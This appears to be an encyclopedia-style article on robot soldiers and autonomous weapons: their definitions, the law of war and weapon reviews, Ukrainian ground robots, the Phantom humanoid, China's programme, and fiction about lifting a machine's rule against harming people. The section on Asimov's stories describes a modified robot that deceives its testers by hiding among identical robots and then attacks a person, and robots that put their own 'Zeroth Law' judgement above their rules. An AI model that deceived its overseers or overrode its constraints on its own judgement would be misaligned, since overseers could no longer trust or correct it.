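# Robot soldiers and the lifting of the rule against machines killing people

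## Robot soldiers, autonomous weapons and the law of war

A robot soldier is a mobile machine that does a soldier's work, including using weapons, whether or not a person steers it. Many of the machines and programs that could go into one come with a rule that they must not injure or kill people. This harm-prevention constraint can be a safety circuit, a behaviour that engineers trained into an AI model, a clause in a licence or a manufacturer's public promise. Armed forces often want the constraint lifted in wartime. Whether they may lift it depends partly on the kind of machine and partly on existing law on killing in war.

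### Body and autonomy

Some robots run on tracks, some walk on four legs, some fly, and a few have roughly the shape of a person. A robot's body determines where it can go and what it can carry. Its autonomy is separate, and refers to the steps it performs without a person. A robot can be autonomous in some steps but not others. For example, a tracked vehicle may find its own way across a field but fire only when an operator presses a button.

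The two most important steps in using a weapon are selecting a target and using force against it. Under remote control, a person at a distance chooses the target and gives the command to fire. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Under supervised autonomy, the weapon also does both itself, but an operator watches and can stop it.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, explains how these weapons work. Sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or a radar signal. When the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the outline of a type of military vehicle, the weapon strikes. The person who switched it on therefore does not know in advance who or what will set it off,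 or exactly when and where. None of this requires AI. On this account, a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, and so is the close-in gun that a warship uses to shoot down incoming missiles.

Four examples show how the definitions work. The easiest is a gun on tracks. A soldier steers it through a video link, chooses each target and fires each burst. It is a robot soldier under remote control, and better navigation software would not make it an autonomous weapon.

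A drone that completes its own final approach is harder to classify. If an operator marks a tank on the screen and the software flies the last stretch because jamming has cut the radio link, a person has chosen the target. The ICRC excludes such "locking on" to a pre-defined target from its definition of an autonomous weapon. If the operator instead sends the same drone out to hit any tank it finds, the drone selects the target and is an autonomous weapon. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired a group of government experts on these weapons, made the same distinction in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he distinguished between a particular formation that military personnel have identified themselves and a class of targets from which the system chooses.

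A fixed sentry gun fires at whatever moves inside its zone. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, classifies it as an autonomous weapon even though a commander can always switch it off, because while it is on it selects and engages targets on its own. The entry contrasts it with a self-aiming rifle, which may time the shot but only after a person has selected the target. The sentry gun is not a robot soldier, because it cannot move.

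Nobody can classify a humanoid with a rifle by looking at it. If an operator picks the targets and pulls the trigger from a distance, it is remote-controlled, like the gun on tracks. If its own software picks the targets, it is an autonomous weapon as well as a robot soldier. An explainer by the Turkish news outlet Anews defines such weapons by what they do, whatever they look like. But the same humanoid might work either way on different days. In den Bosch told the expert group that its wording depends on what a system can do. On that reading, a humanoid that could select and shoot targets by itself would count as an autonomous weapon even while an operator was steering it.

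### Rival definitions

No treaty defines autonomous weapons in general. The closest to an agreed definition is a "working characterization" by the expert group that meets under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In den Bosch reported at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties that the group adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026. It covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target in a way that results in loss of life, without intervention by the person operating them. Türkiye joined the consensus but stated for the record that it considers the characterization descriptive and that future understandings remain open.

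Delegates spent a long time on single words in the definition. An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a civil-society bulletin on the talks, lists the choice of functions among the most debated issues of its week. By December the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's running draft, included "identify". The choice mattered because a weapon that lacks any function the definition requires can escape the rules.

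Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on the wording of a national definition. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the US armed forces, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone has switched it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that an earlier version had "human operator", but also that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to matter little. The definition in British military doctrine of 2017 was much narrower and reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The sentry gun is plainly an autonomous weapon under the American definition but not under the British one, because it cannot understand intent or direction.

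In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) suspect that the British Ministry of Defence had a political motive for its strict 2017 definition, which allowed it to announce that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The ministry adopted a less strict definition in 2022. Lundgren and Wood also object to a definition by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who require at least an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood argue that no army could lawfully field a weapon that rewrites itself in use, because no reviewer could predict its behaviour, and that the definition would therefore make autonomous weapons unlawful before any debate. This objection seems hasty, because Taddeo and Blanchard make the ability to change the system's own rules optional, and a machine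 can change its internal state without learning anything.

Lundgren and Wood concede that a broad definition has drawbacks too. Read literally, the American wording covers combat dogs, and perhaps a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda. They propose keeping a broad base definition, limiting it to machines, and adding further terms for particular purposes. The broad definition is more useful for deciding whether a machine may kill people, because it isolates the issue at the center of most of the argument, which is whether a person chose the target.

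### Reconfiguration

Reconfiguration means arming a machine, changing its software or relicensing it so that it may do what its harm-prevention constraint forbade.

Adding a weapon is the most visible change. For example, a workshop might bolt a rifle mount to a walking robot sold for inspecting factories. The software can stay the same, and if a soldier does all the aiming, the result is a remote-controlled robot soldier.

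A software change can also make a machine usable as an autonomous weapon without altering its appearance. Lundgren and Wood imagine an insurgent who removes the crash-avoidance system from a self-driving car and sends it into the gates of a military base. The car carries no weapon, and removing a restriction is what made it dangerous. They insist that it would be a car used as an autonomous weapon, rather than an autonomous weapon itself, because rules for weapons might otherwise spread to ordinary cars. An update could also turn a gun robot steered by a person into an autonomous weapon overnight by letting it pick its own targets.

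Sometimes neither the hardware nor the software needs to change. In another of Lundgren and Wood's cases, a drone carries missiles but has orders only to observe. When it finds enemy positions, its overseers switch it to "reconnaissance and strike", which permits it to fire the missiles it could already fire. A company likewise changes only the permission when it deletes a ban on military use from its licence.

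The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) draws on experience with other weapons to warn that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons built to attack people, including outside war.

### What the law of war permits

In peacetime the harm-prevention constraint largely matches the law that applies to people, since killing is a crime with narrow exceptions such as self-defence. War between states changes that for soldiers. Members of the armed forces, other than medics and chaplains, are combatants. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, gives combatants the right to take part directly in hostilities. An enemy that captures them may not try them for murder merely for killing its soldiers within the laws of war. In exchange, they are lawful targets themselves, even when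 they pose no immediate threat. Rebels in a civil war have no such immunity from prosecution, and their government can try them.

A robot that does a combatant's work is still legally a weapon, not a combatant. The ICRC insists that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful and answer for it. If the constraint against killing people is lifted from a robot, the right to kill still belongs only to the soldiers who use it, subject to the same legal limits.

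Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and in case of doubt the Protocol presumes that a person is a civilian. Whether someone is protected can depend on intent. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a base for personal gain remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy does not. Some objects are easier to classify than others. A warship or a military radar is a military objective by its nature and remains one. A civilian truck becomes a target when soldiers requisition it and stops being one when they return it, and an identical truck nearby may be full of people fleeing.

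The law forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), which covers those who surrender and those left defenceless by wounds or sickness. It also forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, a long-standing crime known as denying quarter. Surrender has no single agreed sign. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A person's status can change within seconds, and a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender can look to a sensor much like one about to raise a rifle to fire.

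Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee, including indirect effects such as those that follow damage to essential civilian infrastructure. States disagree about whether to weigh the military advantage of each strike or of the attack as a whole. Several, including the United Kingdom and the United States, weigh the whole attack. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as those by several loitering munitions against the radars of one air-defence system, but says that the whole attack must have defined limits.

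To fulfil these duties, attackers must take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, give warning where circumstances allow, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC infers that the law may require attackers to use another weapon instead of an autonomous one if the alternative is feasible and would let a person step in before the strike.

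The operator of a remotely controlled weapon can apply all these rules to a particular target at the time of firing. The ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, so the user has to apply the rules then, to every strike that could follow over the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. It concludes from this that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations. It acknowledges that views differ on what counts as an attack and when one starts.

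The conclusion rests on two claims. The first is that target profiles cannot capture the many signs by which people show they are protected, and better technology could weaken this claim. The second is that the user cannot know, when activating the weapon, who will trigger the strike. This claim is firmer because better sensors would not change it. Russia does not accept that such difficulties justify new prohibitions. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that existing law already applies in full and that these weapons have advantages that can reduce harm.

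### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review, and Article 36 creates no outside body to check the result. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the Protocol. US regulations still require legal reviews, and Türkiye told the expert group that each state should conduct them according to its own obligations.

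A reviewer has to judge the weapon in its normal or expected use, so they must be able to predict what it will do. Software that keeps learning after activation makes that difficult. The ICRC considers an autonomous weapon indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, which would make it unlawful everywhere.

According to the ICRC, a state must review a weapon again after any modification that alters its function or effects. Mounting a rifle on a factory robot clearly requires a review, and so does an update that lets a human-steered robot select targets. A change in what a robot is permitted to do is a less clear case, because the machine itself is unchanged. But an army that bought a robot for scouting and now sends it to shoot people has changed the robot's expected use, and Article 36 covers new methods of warfare as well as new weapons, so the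 better reading is that the duty to review applies here too. A government that wanted to avoid a second review could still argue that it had modified nothing.

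## Armed robots in use and on trial

At the end of 2026, Ukrainian soldiers are fighting with machine guns mounted on small wheeled and tracked robots, which they steer from shelters far behind the front. In the best-described cases, a person decides when to fire. Humanoid robot soldiers are still prototypes. Most figures for both kinds of robot come from armies and manufacturers, who want their robots to look useful, and few outsiders can check them.

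### Ukraine's ground robots

Most of Ukraine's ground robots carry supplies to the front and bring the wounded back. The Swiss broadcaster SRF reported in *Roboter statt Soldaten* that drones watch a strip about 20 kilometres wide on either side of the front line and attack people who enter it. A small robot often gets through where a truck would not, and if a drone hits it, nobody dies. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes a soldier who spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. Russian forces destroyed the first six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back alive.

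The Ukrainian Defence Ministry counted 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in January 2026 and a record 31,398 in October, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) shows a steady rise between those months, giving the ministry's totals as 14,059 for May and 25,143 for August.

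These totals come from Delta, the software in which units log successful missions. Each logged mission earns the unit points to spend on equipment, so units have a reason to log everything they can. Better record-keeping could explain some of the growth, but probably not a fourfold rise in nine months. The ministry also reported that the number of units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and early June, according to *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET. By late August the ministry had signed contracts for more than 22,000 robots that year, almost twice as many as in all of 2025, according to *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026).

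The ministry's monthly totals leave out attacks, so they can't be used to work out how many robots are armed. The most useful figure comes from one unit, the 3rd Assault Brigade. Bidochko reports that about 95 percent of its ground-robot tasks are supply or evacuation and only 2 percent are combat. If the same share held for the whole army, robots would have carried out about 650 combat missions in October. The real number could well be lower, because this brigade was among the first to attack with robots and does so more than most. The share of tasks that are combat is also not the same as the share of robots that are armed, since a robot that guards a trench for two days may count as one task.

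Some armed robots carry guns, while others are used as bombs. One of the most widely used gun robots is the TW 12.7, a vehicle with a Browning machine gun on top, made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid. UNIAN's *Новый этап войны в Украине*, a summary of reporting by the British newspaper The Independent, puts the robot's price at up to $50,000, including the gun. A DevDroid manager told the newspaper that an operator can control ground from a safe place 50 kilometres away and hand over to someone else at the end of a shift. Soldiers load the bomb robots with anti-tank mines or artillery shells and drive them into enemy positions.

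In October 2026, a reporter for the Swiss newspaper Blick watched a soldier operate one of the gun robots. *Unterwegs mit den ukrainischen Kampfrobotern* describes the soldier, from the 159th Mechanised Brigade, driving the robot towards the front at ten kilometres an hour from a room with the blinds down. When the robot reached a crossroads, he pressed the trigger and the gun jammed, so he sent the robot back to the mechanics. This is plain remote control, and the account is good evidence because the reporter was there.

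Some robots help the operator aim. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat put a ground robot ashore on Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of Black Sea coast, where it engaged targets. Bidochko describes its weapon as a remotely operated machine gun with an AI-assisted targeting system. The soldiers of the 123rd Brigade who ran the mission believe it was the first of its kind. "AI-assisted" could mean that software highlights possible targets on a screen or keeps the gun on a target the operator has picked, and neither would make the robot an autonomous weapon.

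### Positions taken and prisoners captured

President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that the 3rd Assault Brigade had, for the first time in the war, captured territory using only ground robots and drones, and that the Russian defenders had surrendered. Mölling and Rácz (2026), in *Wie die Ukraine Bodendrohnen gegen Russland einsetzt*, date the event to mid-April 2026, but UNIAN's summary places it in the Kharkiv region in 2025, so April may have been when the news came out. It may not have been the first such operation, since Bidochko credits another Ukrainian unit, Khartiia, with a fully robotic one in late 2024.

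The claim that no infantry took part also needs qualifying, because UNIAN reported that Ukrainian infantry occupied the positions during the operation. Only robots seem to have carried out the attack itself. The commander of a robot unit told Blick about a similar operation elsewhere, in which robots destroyed the Russian positions and soldiers then moved in without losses.

*Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), a TIME article republished by The Independent (Uganda), reports a second surrender, in late January 2026, when three bloodied Russian soldiers came out of a building and gave themselves up to an armed ground robot. If the robot was under remote control, like the others that reporters describe, an operator watching through its camera recognised the surrender and held fire. So the episode is not evidence that software can recognise a surrender.

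The Third Army Corps, to which the brigade belongs, also uses robots to hold its own positions. UNIAN's *Командир Третьего корпуса Билецкий в комментарии The Guardian* relays an officer's estimate that his unit loses about three robots a day to air attack. In September 2026 the corps began a counter-offensive, called Vivaldi, in which it claims to have retaken 176 square kilometres. One of its commanders, Mykola Zinkevych, told Blick that heavy drones had set robots down 10 to 15 kilometres behind Russian lines, and that the Russians then called off an attack with about 20 armoured vehicles because they feared encirclement. This is the corps's account of its own success, and it is hard for one army to know why the other cancelled an attack.

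In late October, robots attacked Russian positions near the town of Lyman without infantry beside them, according to a report in the German newspaper Bild cited by Ганжа (2026) in *Україна щодня застосовує понад 1000 роботів*. Human operators can still control robots in an attack without infantry, but headlines often fail to distinguish this from an attack without operators.

Russia also uses ground robots for supply runs, but Ukraine's wartime counts of them conflict. Vivdych reported in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that Ukrainian officials claimed to have hit more than 4,000 in 2026 alone, while the General Staff's tally since 2022 stood at 3,213 in late November. A single year's count cannot exceed the total for all five years, so the two offices must be counting different things, or one of them is wrong.

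### The Phantom humanoid

The best-known humanoid built for war is the Phantom MK-1, made by Foundation Future Industries, a start-up in San Francisco. It is about 1.75 metres tall and weighs around 80 kilograms. When TIME visited in February 2026, a Phantom held a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica rifle in turn. Mike LeBlanc, a co-founder, wants it to use any weapon a person can, and argues there is a moral case for sending robots to war instead of soldiers.

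Foundation has research contracts worth a total of $24 million with the US Army, Navy and Air Force. The contracts fund tests of whether its Phantom robot can handle inspection, logistics and weapons, according to Thubron, in *A Trump-linked startup is sending humanoid robots to the Ukraine battlefield*. They are not orders for a fleet of robot soldiers. The company also planned to work with the Marine Corps to train Phantoms to place explosives on doors, so that troops could break in more safely.

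Foundation sent two Phantoms to Ukraine in February. LeBlanc told TIME that they went to support reconnaissance at the front. Sankaet Pathak, the chief executive, later told CNBC that they had delivered and collected cargo in dangerous areas, with support from the US government (Kravchenko, *CNBC*). The robots may have done both. Almost everything public about the trial comes from the company, including its claim that this was the first deployment of a humanoid in a combat theatre. None of these accounts describes a Phantom firing a weapon in Ukraine.

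Foundation admits that the MK-1 did not cope well. It can carry only about 20 kilograms, while a tracked supply robot in Ukraine carries 200 to 600. The MK-1 is also not waterproof, and its battery runs down too soon. The trials also showed that a humanoid needs stronger joints and must be able to get up by itself after a fall, according to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026). The company presented a successor, the MK2, which it says can carry 91 kilograms and withstand rain and dust.

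Foundation says a person keeps the final decision on any use of force. According to Politis' *Η Ουκρανία δοκιμάζει στο πεδίο της μάχης τα πρώτα ανθρωποειδή ρομπότ*, the robot may handle its own movement and navigation, but a human makes any decision that could kill. This is the manufacturer's stated intent, and no outside body has published a test of it. Foundation's defence work is now mostly logistics, but the company has not ruled out armed versions if the US military asks for them. Népszava's *Terminátor helyett Phantom* (2026), relaying Euronews, reported in July that Phantoms might use weapons from 2027.

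Foundation's production plans look unrealistic. The company aimed to build up to 50,000 robots by the end of 2027, for industry as well as for armies, and to lease them for about $100,000 a year each. It told TIME that the MK2 was due in April 2026, but now plans to start early production of the model at the beginning of 2027. To reach 50,000, it would have to build more than 4,000 a month throughout 2027. InternetUA reports that the company ran short of cash in late October and paid salaries late. It is unclear whether any of its research contracts will lead to large orders.

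### China's humanoid programme

Chinese manufacturers accounted for about 95 percent of the world's humanoid robot shipments in 2025, according to BofA Global Research. In September 2026 the Reuters reporter Eduardo Baptista published a review of more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, academic papers, patents and other records on the military use of these robots. It is the most thorough public account of the Chinese military's programme, and it comes from outside the armed forces.

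The records show that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is interested in humanoid robots and has started to spend small sums on research equipment. In May 2025 it invited bids to supply one humanoid robot. Four months later, a notice with a contact address at the National University of Defense Technology called for a system for humanoid perception and "dexterous operation". In June 2026 the PLA budgeted about $300,000 for a system to collect and label the camera, radar and motion data that engineers use to train humanoids. Baptista could not establish whether anyone had won the contracts for the robot or the perception system.

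The plans are more ambitious than the purchases. In a paper of August 2025, researchers at the same university modelled an assault on an occupied building. Six "combat robots", which could be humanoids, robot dogs or vehicles, split into two teams and clear the building room by room alongside troops. The researchers assumed equipment they expected to be available in five to ten years. They did not specify which weapons the robots would carry, when they would be allowed to fire or what they would do if they met civilians. An article in the PLA's newspaper a month earlier did discuss permission to fire, and described a hypothetical case in which a robot shot at a living target after a human had verified it.

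Baptista found no evidence that China has deployed an armed humanoid with an operational unit. The closest thing to a product is Fuxi, a full-size humanoid that the state arms company Norinco advertises for sentry duty, reconnaissance and patrols. Norinco says an operator can control it remotely. The records do not show how many Fuxi robots exist or whether any has carried a weapon. They cover only the part of the programme that China left public, so secret work could be further along. But military researchers everywhere write papers about weapons their armies never buy.

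The United States is at a similar stage. In 2025, the US Army launched a competition for "militarized humanoid capabilities", with up to ten finalists and as much as $1.25 million for follow-on contracts.

### Technical limits

Power is the most basic problem. A tracked robot in Ukraine usually runs for about eight hours. A humanoid uses energy just to stay upright, and has less room for batteries.

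Balance is another problem for humanoids, which fall over when they lose power, while tracked robots stay where they are. During TIME's visit a Phantom crashed to the floor more than once. A humanoid has around 20 motors, and a minor fault in any of them can disable it. Mud, which also stops tracked robots, can only make this worse. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told Baptista that robots on wheels, tracks or four legs would generally be cheaper for simple scouting and supply, and that humanoids might be useful in buildings, tunnels and ships, where hands and feet help with climbing.

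The robot that Blick's reporter watched had to drive home because its gun jammed. A soldier might have cleared the jam on the spot. A humanoid with good hands could in principle do the same, and could use the rifles and vehicles that armies already own. Foundation claims that its new control system can learn a physical task from as few as 60 human demonstrations, but learning a task in a workshop is much easier than doing it in the rain under fire.

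Of robots' limits, perception matters most to whether they should be allowed to choose targets. Aaron Johnson, a professor of mechanical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told Baptista that battlefields vary in ways that challenge robots unpredictably. TIME gives the example of a child who runs at a soldier with open scissors. A person sees at once that there is little danger, but software might detect only a fast approach and a blade. A remote operator can make that judgement if the picture is clear and the radio link holds. Jamming often breaks the link, which is one reason armies want more autonomous robots.

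### What outsiders can know about a single attack

The South Korean company Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1, a fixed sentry gun, for the border with North Korea, where South Korea tested it in 2010. It detects people with cameras and heat sensors. People have argued for years about whether it can fire by itself. The company maintained that it could not fire without a human command, but other published descriptions included an automatic mode. Both could be accurate if the gun had such a mode and its users kept it switched off. It would then still be an autonomous weapon under a definition based on what a system can do.

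The same difficulty is more serious when people have died. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) covered the strike in August, and The Insider attributes the finding to The New York Times. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, operators sent the drone towards the area of the station, and its software then picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks it had been trained to recognise.

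In the wreckage, the investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer but no communication antennas. A drone without an antenna cannot take orders in flight, so this is strong evidence that nobody was steering it at the end. It is weaker evidence about who chose the target, because the drone could have had the same hardware whether its operators marked those particular fuel tanks before launch or sent it to look for any fuel tanks. The investigators concluded that the software chose the target. They may well be right, but some of them were Ukrainian officials, and Ukraine is a party to the war.

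Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, the founder of the Ukrainian manufacturer Aero Center, has made a similar claim about its drones. He said that ten quadcopters searched an area near Bakhmut in a "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever they recognised as a target. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, relaying New Scientist, reports that the operators had no video and could not intervene. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found a few dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. There is no recording of the attack, and other weapons might have killed the soldiers, since this was an active front. Aero Center also gains from the story because it sells such drones. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, adds that nobody knows how well the drones chose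 their targets compared with human pilots.

Kokhanovskyi said that the test was not repeated because the Defence Ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. A major in the Third Army Corps, who had no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control. But TIME reported that Ukrainian quadcopters can attack soldiers with no human involved when communications fail. These accounts conflict if the drone finds its target after the link breaks, but not if an operator confirms the target beforehand. A video of the strike would not show which had happened. An investigator would need the drone's software settings and a log of the operator's commands, which armies have good military reasons to keep secret.

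## The rule that a machine must not harm people, and how it is lifted

The best-known rule against machines harming people comes from fiction. In 1942 the American writer Isaac Asimov published "Runaround", a short story in which engineers build three laws into every robot. Under the First Law, a robot must not injure any person, and must not let anyone come to harm through inaction. The Second Law requires robots to obey people, except where an order conflicts with the First. The Third requires them to protect themselves, unless this conflicts with the first two. Because orders rank below the First Law, no commander can make one of Asimov's robots shoot anybody, and an army that wanted to use one as a soldier would have to change that law.

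### A village under attack

Suppose a robot with a rifle guards a village of 200 people, and 12 armed raiders arrive to kill everyone in it. The robot can stop them only by shooting them. The injury clause forbids it to shoot, since the raiders are human too, and the inaction clause forbids it to stand by. Every option breaks the First Law. The fault is in the rule, so a more intelligent robot would face the same problem.

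Asimov considered a similar case in "Evidence" (1946), where two characters discuss a madman who is about to set fire to an occupied house. They agree that a robot would try to stop him without killing him. If the man died anyway, the robot might go mad from having broken the First Law in order to keep it.

Dropping either clause removes the conflict. With only the injury clause, the robot stands by while the villagers die. This is a terrible outcome, but the robot can always obey the rule by doing nothing. With only the inaction clause, the robot may shoot the raiders, but then nothing in the rule protects a raider who has surrendered, or a bystander whose death would save two other people.

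Sankaet Pathak's company, Foundation, makes the Phantom humanoid and takes its name from Asimov's fiction. According to *Armed robots are on the horizon, as Silicon Valley pitches new* (The Spokesman-Review, July 2026), Pathak focuses on the law's inaction clause and argues that armed robots will eventually be able to help protect people. He also changes whom the rule protects. He says his goal is to protect "innocent people", while Asimov's law covers every human being, including the raiders. Most people would think that a guard who shot the raiders had acted rightly, so Pathak's rule may well be better than Asimov's, but a robot that followed it would need some way to tell who is innocent.

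### Stories about changing the rule

Several stories are thought experiments about what might happen if people changed the rule or never had one. They can expose a gap in a rule, but because an author decides how each story ends, they are not evidence of how likely a disaster is.

In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947), people on a government research project work for short periods near gamma radiation. Doses that are safe for them ruin the robots' brains, and the robots keep destroying themselves by rushing in to rescue people who are in no danger. To stop this, the government has the manufacturer build a few robots without the inaction clause, so that they still may not harm a human being but need not rescue one.

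The robot psychologist Susan Calvin points out that a modified robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time. Dropping the weight would be harmless as long as the robot meant to catch it. Once the weight was falling, the robot could decide not to catch it, which would count only as inaction. The shortened law therefore permits a killing in two steps, even though its injury clause remains. Nobody had noticed that the injury clause depended on the inaction clause to prevent this.

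Then an irritated worker tells one of the modified robots to go and lose itself. It hides among 62 identical-looking robots that have the full First Law, and it coaches them so that Calvin cannot pick it out with her tests. When she finally identifies it with a trick, it begins to attack her, and radiation disables it. The government had a sensible and narrow reason for the change, but it kept the change secret and did not mark the robots. A real army that updated the software of some of its robots could easily lose track of which ones it had changed.

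Asimov later added an exception in his novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), where robots arrive at a "Zeroth Law" that ranks above the other three. It says that a robot may not harm humanity or allow humanity to come to harm, so a robot may injure a person for humanity's sake. Giskard, the first robot to act on it, cannot be certain that his choice will turn out well for humanity, and the doubt destroys his brain. In a sequel, his successor Daneel admits that in practice "we could never decide", because humanity is an abstraction and harm to it can't be judged the way injury to a person can. In the village, a robot under the Zeroth Law would act on its forecast for the whole species, so whoever supplied the forecast would largely decide who died. The robot might shoot the raiders, do nothing or even side with them.

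The Czech playwright Karel Čapek imagined machines with no such law in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot". A factory makes artificial people and sells them as cheap labour. When workers in America revolt and smash the robots, people give the robots firearms to use against the rebels. Governments then turn robots into soldiers, and many wars follow. In the second act, newspapers report that robot soldiers have killed more than 700,000 citizens in occupied territory and that robot infantry in Madrid has fired on a crowd, killing or wounding 9,000. When a servant asks why the factory keeps selling robots as soldiers, Helena, the manager's wife, answers that he cannot know what buyers want them for and has to fill the orders. The manager dismisses the wars as "passing troubles".

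The 700,000 citizens die, apparently on a commander's orders, before the play's famous ending, in which the robots rise up and wipe out almost all of humanity. At that point the robots still do what their owners tell them. Better control over the robots would not have saved the citizens, because the people in control wanted them dead. A rule against harming people would have saved them if the governments could not remove it.

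### Absolute, threshold and conditional constraints

An absolute constraint holds whatever the consequences. A threshold constraint stops applying once the consequences of keeping it would be bad enough. A conditional constraint holds only while a stated condition lasts, such as the country being at peace. The First Law's injury clause is absolute. The Zeroth Law turns it into a threshold constraint whose threshold nobody can measure.

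A threshold constraint can at least use numbers. Suppose the robot in the village may kill if it expects to save more than ten lives for each life it takes. If it is certain that the raiders will murder all 200 villagers, killing the 12 raiders saves about 17 lives for each one taken, so it may shoot. If it thinks there is only a 50 percent chance of a massacre, and that the raiders will otherwise just steal grain, it expects to save 100 people, or about eight for each raider, so it may not shoot. Only the robot's estimate differs between the two cases, so anyone who could feed it false reports of a massacre could make it fire. Somebody also has to choose the threshold, and it is hard to see why it should be ten rather than two.

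A conditional constraint requires less judgement from the robot. It might permit shooting at enemy fighters once the government has declared that the area is at war. The robot then has to recognise an enemy fighter, but not predict how many villagers would die. This is closer to how the law of war treats enemy combatants. However, the condition may not match the danger well. The robot would have to let the raiders kill everyone if they were bandits and there was no war, while during a war it could shoot an enemy unit that was asleep ten kilometres away.

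People who want to lift the constraint in wartime often justify it with a threshold, arguing that the enemy is about to kill a great many people, but the order they issue depends on a condition, that the war is still going on. If there is little fighting for a year, the threshold argument no longer holds but the robots stay armed. A threshold constraint would come back into force by itself as the danger shrank, while a conditional one stays lifted until the war ends, and even then someone has to remove the guns or reinstall the old software.

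Absolute constraints are also much easier to check. An inspector who finds a rifle on a robot that must never carry one has found a violation. Under a threshold or conditional constraint, the inspector would also have to find out why the rifle was there and whether the reason still applied. This is a good argument for an absolute rule, even for someone who believes that a robot should shoot in rare cases. But people will die because of the rule if those cases are more common than they seem.

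### Where the constraint sits

In Asimov's stories, engineers build the rule into the robot's brain, where the robot cannot bypass it. Constraints on real machines are often external, and people can lift many of them without modifying the machine itself.

| Form of the constraint | Who can lift it | Would outsiders notice? | How easily can someone restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical design, such as a circuit that stops the motors near people, or the lack of a weapon mount | Anyone who has the robot and a workshop | Yes, if there is a gun on top; no, if someone has disconnected a circuit | Easily on one robot, slowly across thousands |
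| Maker's public pledge | The maker's management | Only if the company announces it or its staff talk | The maker can renew the promise in a day, but this does not disarm robots it has already sold |
| Licence terms | The maker, by waiving them; a buyer can also ignore them | Rarely, since most contracts are private | Easily for new sales, with difficulty for old ones |
| Trained behaviour | Whoever can retrain or replace the software | Hardly ever, because the robot looks the same | By reinstalling the old software, if someone kept a copy and can reach every robot |
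| Military directive | The ministry or government that issued it | Yes, if the directive is public; waivers may be secret | Quickly, by a new order, if the leadership wants it |
| Treaty | Each member state, by withdrawing; a state can also cheat | Yes, if it withdraws; perhaps not if it cheats | Slowly, because other states may have left too |

Only physical design and trained behaviour can stop a robot from injuring someone when its user wants it to. The other forms bind people and organisations, and they work only if those people comply or somebody can make them. They can still be useful. Someone may easily defeat a physical constraint by bolting a rifle to a walking robot that wasn't designed to carry one, but a contract at least gives the maker grounds to sue.

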